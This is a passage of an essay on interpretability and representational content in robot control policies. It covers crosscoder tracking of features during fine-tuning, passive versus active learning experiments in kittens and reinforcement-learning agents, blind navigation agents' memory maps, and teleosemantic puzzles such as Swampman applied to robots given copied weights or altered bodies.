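The training objective seems to matter, since VLA-JEPA predicts the future only during training and still has a much higher share of predictive features than π0.5. But the classification favours models that predict images. When Mai and colleagues labelled 315 features by hand, they found 18 that were clearly predictive, none of them from an ordinary VLA. The classifier therefore had no examples of predictive features from a policy such as π0.5.

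It also treats features that anticipate movements oddly. One measure is how well a feature predicts the robot's next actions, and the fitted formula for LIBERO counts this strongly towards "reactive" and slightly against "predictive". A feature that reliably precedes the closing of the gripper could therefore be classed as reactive. An ordinary VLA computes a whole sequence of movements in advance, so it might contain many such features and still score close to zero.

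A control experiment on FastWAM also casts doubt on whether these features predict the future. Future consistency fell, as expected, when the researchers shuffled the time steps or used random directions, but it hardly fell when they reversed time. A feature for a red mug that stays in view would give the same result, because it matches the scene a second earlier as well as a second later. Mai and colleagues accept that their controls don't establish a direction in time, and that the link between predictive features and better behaviour is only an association.

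### Following a feature through training

All these comparisons are between populations of features. If the share of general features falls during fine-tuning, a general feature may have become narrow, or it may have disappeared while an unrelated narrow one formed. To tell which happened, researchers have to follow individual features from one checkpoint to the next. This is difficult when a separate SAE is trained for each checkpoint, because two SAEs may learn different dictionaries even if the network hasn't changed.

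A crosscoder avoids that problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, used one to study how a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. For an input x, let aₜ(x) be the activations of the checkpoint at stage t. The crosscoder computes

f(x) = g(Σₜ Wₜ aₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + bₜ

The first line combines the activations of all checkpoints into a single list of feature values, most of which g keeps at zero. The second line reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with its own decoder Dₜ. Feature i therefore has one value per input but a separate direction φᵢ at each checkpoint, given by column i of Dₜ.

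That direction can rotate or change in length, and the two have different consequences. Suppose φ starts as (3, 4) and a later part of the network reads it by multiplying with w = (0.6, 0.8), which gives 5. If training rotates φ to (−4, 3), the reading drops to 0, although the feature is as strong as before and a new reader could recover it. If φ shrinks to (0.3, 0.4), the reading is 0.5, and small disturbances can now drown it out. A feature also becomes harder to read if another one rotates towards it. Masip and colleagues measure this by

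Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

Two features at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have C = 1. If the second rotates to (0.6, 0.8), C falls to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74.

They also worked out which features a new task puts at risk, using a simplified network with one layer of features and one reader w. The average change in φᵢ during training on the new task is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ E[fᵢfⱼ] − βᵢ) w

where γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how much the reader relies on feature j, and βᵢ = E[y fᵢ] is how closely feature i goes with the correct output y. If no mug ever appears in the new task, the mug feature fᵢ is always 0. Both terms in the brackets are then 0, and the direction doesn't change, unless the training method shrinks all weights anyway. If mugs stand around in the new scenes but have nothing to do with the task, βᵢ is close to 0 while the first term can be large. Training then alters the mug feature without any pressure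 to keep it readable. In simulations of this kind, tasks that shared active but irrelevant features caused more forgetting than tasks with separate features. A robot's mug feature might therefore suffer more from new recordings with mugs in the background than from recordings without mugs.

Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five image-classification tasks in turn and used a crosscoder to track the features most important to each task. Those features mostly faded once training moved on to other tasks. Adjusting the readout to the features' new directions restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, so rotation of the features did not explain most of the lost accuracy. Features in two earlier layers grew stronger. This was a small demonstration on an image classifier, and robot policies may behave differently.

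### What makes it the same feature

Someone who says fine-tuning changed a feature's meaning from "mug" to "that spot" assumes it is still the same feature. The test for whether it is the same feature can't be whether it has the same meaning, because then no feature could change its meaning.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single value per input, shared by all checkpoints, so by construction a feature responds to the same inputs at every checkpoint. Only its direction and strength can vary. Suppose the direction (1, 0) is active for mugs in an early checkpoint and for bowls in a later one. A crosscoder would most naturally represent this as two features, one for mugs whose direction shrinks from (1, 0) to zero, and one for bowls whose direction grows from zero to (1, 0). A researcher who identified features by their direction would describe the same activations as one feature that changed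 what it responds to.

If features are identified by direction, then rotating all the directions in a layer would count as replacing every feature, even if the next layer were adjusted to match and the network behaved exactly as before. Value vectors are easier to track because each keeps its place in the network however much its entries change, but they may still mix several concepts.

A more promising criterion is continuity. Researchers could save checkpoints often enough that directions barely move between them, and link each direction to its nearest neighbour in the next checkpoint. After thousands of small steps, a feature that began by responding to mugs might respond to a spot on the table, and it would still count as the same feature because the path is unbroken. Researchers could therefore track a feature as its meaning changes, without assuming what it means at any point. But continuity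 doesn't determine which feature is the original when a path forks, as when "mug" gradually splits into "mug seen from above" and "mug seen from the side". Masip and colleagues warn that such splits can come from the dictionary rather than the network, and Swann and colleagues note on their project website that an SAE feature isn't guaranteed to be a single concept.

Teleosemanticists need a criterion for this more than anyone, because on their theories a state gets its content from what earlier states of the same kind did. Descent determines which earlier organs count for a heart, but which earlier states count for a feature depends on how researchers trace it. Two ways of tracing could therefore give one state two histories, and so two contents. Theories based only on a state's present role, such as Piccinini's or Dennett's, avoid this problem when they are used to explain what a feature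 means now, but not when they are used to claim that its meaning has changed.

For many practical purposes, researchers don't need to decide whether a feature is still the same one after fine-tuning. They can train a probe to read the mug's position from the policy's internal states before fine-tuning, then apply the frozen probe afterwards. If the frozen probe fails but a newly trained one succeeds, the information is still there in a different form, and anything that relied on the old form may need to adapt. If both fail, fine-tuning has probably removed the information or left it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If the frozen probe works in familiar scenes but fails when the mug moves, the old signal may now depend on the mug being in its usual place.

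## Whether the agent must have acted for itself

Engineers can train a policy on recordings of people moving mugs, freeze its weights and load them into an arm that has never moved. Some theories imply that this arm lacks something an arm with its own experience would have. This could mean that a network can't acquire certain states without acting, which researchers can test by comparing learners that act with learners that only receive data. Or it could mean that having acted in the past is part of what makes a state be about mugs, even if a network could reach the same state without acting.

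Experiments alone can't settle the second claim, because two robots with the same weights, body and input will make the same movements whatever their pasts. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such cases to sunburn. Two patches of red skin may be alike in every cell, but only the one the sun burned is sunburned, and nobody could tell which by examining the skin.

Psychologists who study perception have a related dispute about how learning depends on movement. In *Rediscovering Richard Held*, Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) call movement a contextual factor if it only makes learning easier, an enabling factor if learning can't happen without it, and a constitutive factor if it is part of what learning is.

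### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In the best-known experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day over eight weeks, put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its walking pulled the other around, so both saw much the same thing. The researchers then tested them on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, but the kittens that had been pulled showed no sign of doing so.

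In a follow-up, Held's group let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking but failed it with the other. This is better evidence than the original result, because kittens that were only frightened or sluggish after weeks of riding should have failed with both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. One group suspected that passengers paid less attention to their surroundings. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention could judge depth on the cliff without having walked, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them could not. Bermejo and colleagues point out that the attentive kittens weren't wholly passive, since they could move their heads.

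Held also tested people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to compensate when they walked about, but not when they rode in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Controlling the wheelchair was their own action, so "acting for oneself" doesn't describe precisely enough what helps. Bermejo and colleagues distinguish between starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring it. Some later studies found that people could adapt to prisms without moving at all. By the 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that a person's own movements help with such learning but aren't essential.

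### A network that learns from another network's actions

The passengers on the carousel had no record of the commands that moved the walking kittens' legs, so they had little chance to learn how those commands change what a kitten sees. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) removed this difference. An active network played video games and learned from the results. A passive network with the same architecture but different random starting weights trained on the same recordings in the same order, including every action and reward. It played only when the researchers tested it.

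Both networks learned a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, Q̄ is a slightly older copy of Q, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn from data that was enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

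For example, suppose that in some state, moving left is worth 1 point and moving right is worth nothing. The active network has learned this and nearly always moves left, so the recordings contain almost no moves to the right. The passive network, which started out different, estimates that moving right is worth 1.2 points. When it plays, it moves right and scores nothing, but that attempt never enters its training data. The active network would have corrected the same mistake soon after making it.

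Further results fit this explanation. When the passive network generated 10 to 20 per cent of its own training data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared. In another version, the researchers copied a partly trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started with the original's skill, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

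The passive network played as well as the active one when it took over the active network's lower layers and trained only the last layer itself. So a network can use features it didn't acquire by acting, at least if another network acquired them that way.

Even these experiments don't show that a learner has to act. Each update depends only on the network's current weights and the batch of data. If the passive network had also started with the active one's weights, it would have received the same updates and ended up with the same weights without ever playing. The passive network lacked data about its own likely mistakes. Learners usually get such data by acting, but a log could contain it by design or by chance.

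### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

An agent that does learn by acting can acquire surprisingly rich internal states. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents to find their way through copies of real houses without sight or touch. The agent receives only the position of its goal and its own position and heading, both relative to where it started. It can step forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Stopping at the goal earns 2.5 points, and every other action earns

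r = −Δd − 0.001

where Δd is the change in the shortest walkable distance to the goal. A full step in the right direction therefore earns 0.249. Nothing in the reward mentions walls or maps.

The agent reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of runs in houses it had never entered, usually by following walls. The researchers also scored the efficiency of its paths. A failed run scored zero, and a successful one scored the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the agent walked. The agent averaged 62.9 per cent, which is about the score for walking 16 metres when the shortest route was 10 metres. An agent without memory almost never reached the goal.

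A linear probe on the agent's memory, a list of 3,072 numbers, identified collisions with 98 per cent accuracy. For an agent without touch, a collision is a forward command that doesn't change its position as usual. Sensorimotor theories emphasise this kind of link between an action and its effect. But the network receives its last action and its position as input, so a network trained on another agent's recordings might well learn to detect collisions too.

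Wijmans and colleagues then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area that was open in both the plan and the real house by the area that was open in either. The average was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the same paths. Both networks had received the same sensations, so the difference comes from how training changed the way the agent stores them. Some of the detail comes from the decoder, which had learned what houses are like. For instance, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall opposite it.

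The researchers tested whether the memory could guide behaviour by giving it to a second blind agent with the same start and goal as the first. The second agent took shortcuts, left out the first agent's detours, and scored 85.0 for efficiency. It did as well when going from the goal back to the start.

The improvement from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates what the memory contributed. A second agent with an empty memory still scored about 72, partly because the researchers left out runs that the first agent had failed, and these had counted as zeros in the first agent's average. The remaining 13 points are a fairer measure of the memory's effect, which is still large.

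The second agent shows that a memory can be useful to an agent that did none of the exploring. It had never been in the house, yet it avoided dead ends that another agent had discovered. However, it had learned by acting in other houses, where it started each run with a memory of this kind, so it had used such memories before.

The study doesn't show that acting is necessary for a map, because the researchers didn't train an agent to imitate recordings of the same runs. Acting for reward also wasn't always enough to produce one. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes there and never succeeded anywhere else. The researchers also found no convincing evidence of maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras. They suspect that agents with sight can use simpler strategies, so training is less likely to produce a map.

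### Policies that learn from demonstrations

Imitation-trained VLAs are the most obvious challenge to the claim that an agent has to act to learn. π0.5 learned to handle groceries from people's movements, and it still found the groceries in more than half of runs after they had moved 14 cm. It could evidently do this without having reached for things itself.

A defender of the claim can answer that somebody did the reaching when the demonstrations were recorded. Unlike what the carousel's passengers experienced, the recordings include commands as well as images, but they contain much less about what happens after the policy's own errors. Suppose the arm has a 1 per cent chance at each step of ending up somewhere no demonstrator took it. The chance of getting through 200 steps without this happening is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The failed runs in π0.7's training data cover some of these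 situations, but earlier models produced those failures.

Policies trained by reward, which practise the task, seem to cope better with unfamiliar conditions than policies trained on demonstrations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment called RL4VLA, in which policies trained by reward succeeded in about 75 per cent of runs outside the training conditions, compared with about 55 per cent for policies trained on demonstrations. Within the training conditions, the figures were 94 and 78 per cent. Reruns of the reward training gave similar results.

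Success rates don't show whether practice changes what the internal states respond to. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) applied probes to vision-language models at several points during reinforcement learning in four environments. Probe accuracy stayed about the same in the part of the network that first processes the image but rose in the middle and final layers of the language model. This suggests practice taught the models little about seeing and more about which visual information to pass on. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some of the changes reinforcement learning makes to a VLA's action expert encode task outcomes, and that steering with them improves the policy further.

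A policy can also carry information about outcomes without having learned from any. Jin and colleagues could predict success from OpenVLA's activations almost perfectly, although OpenVLA had learned only by imitation. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trains a probe on a frozen policy's features and uses it to choose between possible actions. The policy doesn't make that choice itself, so this is another signal that goes unused unless an engineer adds a use for it.

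These studies can't isolate the effect of acting, because a policy that practises also receives different data. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could save everything one policy encounters during practice, train a second policy to imitate the successful runs in that log, and look for features that only the first has. If they found none, acting would matter to these features mainly because it provides data.

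### Swampman

Even if an agent could learn any of its states without acting, a state might still need a certain past to be about anything. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing beside it. His body is destroyed, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, appears to recognise his friends and seems to go on writing his article. Davidson held that Swampman recognises nobody, because it has never met anyone, and means nothing by "house", because it never learned the word.

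Teleosemantics holds that states get their content from what selection or learning kept them for. Swampman has no such history, so the theory seems to imply that none of its states are about anything, including the one that makes it duck when a ball flies at its head.

Many teleosemanticists, including Millikan and Neander, accept this. They say their theory is about what content is in real creatures, and that intuitions about an impossible coincidence are poor evidence against it. Dretske compares Swampman to an exact replica of his car, stuck fuel gauge included, assembled by a freak accident. His gauge is broken, but the replica's isn't, because it never acquired the function of showing how much fuel there is. The comparison makes it easier to accept that Swampman can't represent things wrongly than that it can't represent them correctly. But when Swampman ducks, "it saw the ball" seems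 to explain the movement as well as it would for Davidson.

Another reply is to base functions on what states do now. On an account such as Piccinini's, Swampman's visual states have functions as soon as they contribute stably to its survival. But this makes it harder to say what a damaged state is for, because the state may no longer make the contribution that would give it a function.

Shea's conditions allow a compromise in which states gradually gain content through use. On his account, one source of functions is a past contribution to the system's own survival. After Swampman has avoided a few cars, the states that helped it do so begin to qualify as having content. Oddly, this means that representing the car explains how Swampman avoids the hundredth one but not the first, although the same mechanism works in the same way both times.

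### Weights in a robot that has never moved

Like Swampman, a robot with copied weights has no past of its own, but its weights didn't arise by coincidence. Training set their values by keeping what worked, and copying preserved those values. A new heart has the function of pumping before its first beat because of what earlier hearts did. On Millikan's theory, a copied feature can be about mugs in the same way the first time it becomes active. Swampman's problem would arise only for weights that matched a trained policy's by accident.

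On views that require an agent to have acted for itself, the copy lacks original content. Piccinini, for example, thinks original content requires learning from the effects of one's own movements, and the new arm has not made any. But suppose the two game-playing networks had started with the same weights. They would go through exactly the same updates and differ only in that one is connected to the game. If only the connected network acquired original content, nothing inside either network would reflect that difference. One could avoid this result by treating the two as copies of a single learner. By the same reasoning, though, an arm with copied weights would share the past of every arm those weights have controlled, so requiring an agent to learn from its own past would no longer exclude much.

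Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, offers a formal model that helps to separate these different pasts. An agent has a body B, sensors S and a set of possible actions A. These determine which observations o it gets from the world. Its sensorimotor history up to time t is

H = (o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

and its representation is

R = ρ(H, κ)

where κ is the purpose or context and ρ is whatever process turns the history into a representation. The model has no experiments behind it, and it doesn't say what R is about. But it makes clear that H is a record of what the agent has sensed and done, so two agents with the same ρ can have different representations in front of the same mug. Training would belong in ρ, and the model takes ρ as given. Copying weights copies ρ. Engineers can then change the sensors, the body or the history one at a time.

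### The same weights behind a mirrored camera

Suppose engineers load the weights into an otherwise identical arm whose cameras flip the image left to right. A mug 10 cm to the left now appears 10 cm to the right. The mug activates the feature that mugs on the right activated in the original robot, so the arm reaches right and misses by 20 cm. This is the same kind of fault as the upside-down camera, and the theories describe it differently.

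| View | Copy in an identical body | Copy with a mirrored camera, before it learns anything |
|---|---|---|
| Content read from features | Same labels as in the original | A retrained probe reads "left", while steering still suggests "right" |
| Millikan and Neander | Same content, inherited with the weights | "Mug on the right", which is false |
| Functions from designers and users | Content once people put the robot to use | An error, because the owner wants the mug |
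| Piccinini | A function through its usefulness to people, but no original content | Little or no function, because the state no longer helps anyone |
| Bickhard | Same content at once, if the original had expectations and could detect their failure | Same expectations, which now fail |
| O'Regan and Noë | Same mastery at once | Mastery lost, because movements now change the image by different rules |
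| Varela and colleagues | Nothing at stake, so no meaning | No meaning |
| Hutto and Myin | A skill without content | A skill that no longer suits the body |
| Dennett and Egan | Same description, because it predicts the same behaviour | "It acts as if the mug were on the right" for Dennett, and the same computation for Egan |

Suppose the engineers also reverse the arm's sideways commands. The mug on the left still activates the feature that meant "right" in the original robot, but the command that used to move the arm to the right now moves it to the left, so the grasp succeeds. If the feature keeps its inherited content, as Millikan's theory suggests, the robot succeeds using a false state, because the second reversal cancels the first. If the engineers reversed both deliberately, then on an account based on designers' purposes, the feature can mean "left" from the start. For Bickhard,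 the state indicates that a certain command will meet resistance, which is true, and the terms "left" and "right" belong to an observer's description.

The inherited content would still show up in one place, the robot's response to instructions. If told to take the left-hand mug, this robot would take the right-hand one, because it inherited the connection between the word and the feature with its weights.

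If only the camera is reversed, and the robot keeps learning from its own attempts, the old "right" feature may come to guide reaches to the left. On Millikan's theory, the feature's content changes once learning has kept it because it guides reaches that way, though the change does not happen at any particular grasp. Engineers could get the same result without any attempts by training the policy on mirrored recordings. Bermejo and colleagues would probably not count that as perceptual learning. On their enactive account, an agent learns to perceive by engaging in an activity that can go well or badly for it, because otherwise it has no way to tell which adjustments are correct. But this is an account of learning, so someone could accept it and still hold that the retrained robot's states are about mugs.

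### The same weights in another body

The same command has different effects on different arms. If the policy commands the shoulder to turn 10 degrees, the end of a 60 cm arm moves about 10 cm, and the end of a 90 cm arm moves about 16 cm. If a state guided the shorter arm to mugs 10 cm to the left, and the same state is active when the longer arm reaches for a mug at that distance, the hand overshoots.

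Millikan can say that the state is true, because there is a mug 10 cm to the left, and that the new arm uses it badly. On Bickhard's view the state is false, because it indicates that this command will end in contact, and the command doesn't. Both found an error in the state itself when the camera was mirrored, so their theories disagree about the new arm but not about the camera. If the policy specified hand positions and another program worked out the joint angles for each arm, the overshoot would disappear. The answer then depends on whether that program is part of the agent.

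Some changes of body affect which actions are possible, not only how far things move. An 8 cm gripper can't close around a 9 cm mug, so in that body a state that indicates a mug would be right but one that indicates something graspable would be wrong. Infants face a similar problem when they learn to walk. Bermejo and colleagues describe Karen Adolph's studies, in which infants who had learned to avoid risky drops while crawling had to learn this again as walkers. On a view that ties content to possible actions, the drop looks different to the child because she can do different things about it. Someone who separates perception from action could say that she always saw the drop and had to learn what it meant for her new way of moving.

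### The same weights with a different memory

A robot's past within a single run matters on almost every view that allows its internal states to have content. Two copies of the blind agent may stand at the same spot with the same goal, one with an empty memory and the other with a memory of the house. They will take different routes, and the difference in memory is physically present in their activations, so we can find it without looking into their distant history.

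The transplanted memories show that this past need not be the agent's own. The second agent's memory can be about the house even if the agent has never been there. Remembering a place normally requires having been there, so we shouldn't say that the agent remembers the house. But a person who reads a friend's directions can likewise have true beliefs about a route she has never taken.

Researchers could test for error by giving an agent the memory of a different house. If the agent tried to take a shortcut through a wall where the other house has a door, we would naturally say that the memory misrepresented the house the agent was in. Millikan could say this because training had selected memories because they matched the agent's own house. On a Level 1 view, we could say only that the memory still carries information about the other house.

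A correct memory also has to line up with the agent's present position. Wijmans and colleagues gave both agents the same coordinate system. If they had shifted the second agent's origin by 2 metres, every distance within the remembered layout would still have been right, but every wall would have been 2 metres from its remembered position.

Mastrogiovanni analyses an error of the same form. Two robots estimate when a moving object will reach a hand-off point, and they can check only the difference between their estimates. Estimates of 5 and 3 seconds give the same difference as 6 and 4, so the check can't reveal an error that both estimates share. A shared error is harmless if the robots only have to coordinate with each other, but not if they have to meet the object. One observation of the object passing a known landmark is enough to correct both estimates.

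The blind agent could use a wall as the landmark by bumping into it. If it hits the wall 2 metres too early, something is wrong, and hitting a second wall in another direction would help it work out how far the whole map has shifted. Another agent could supply the map, but this agent has to bump into the walls itself unless someone else tells it where it is.
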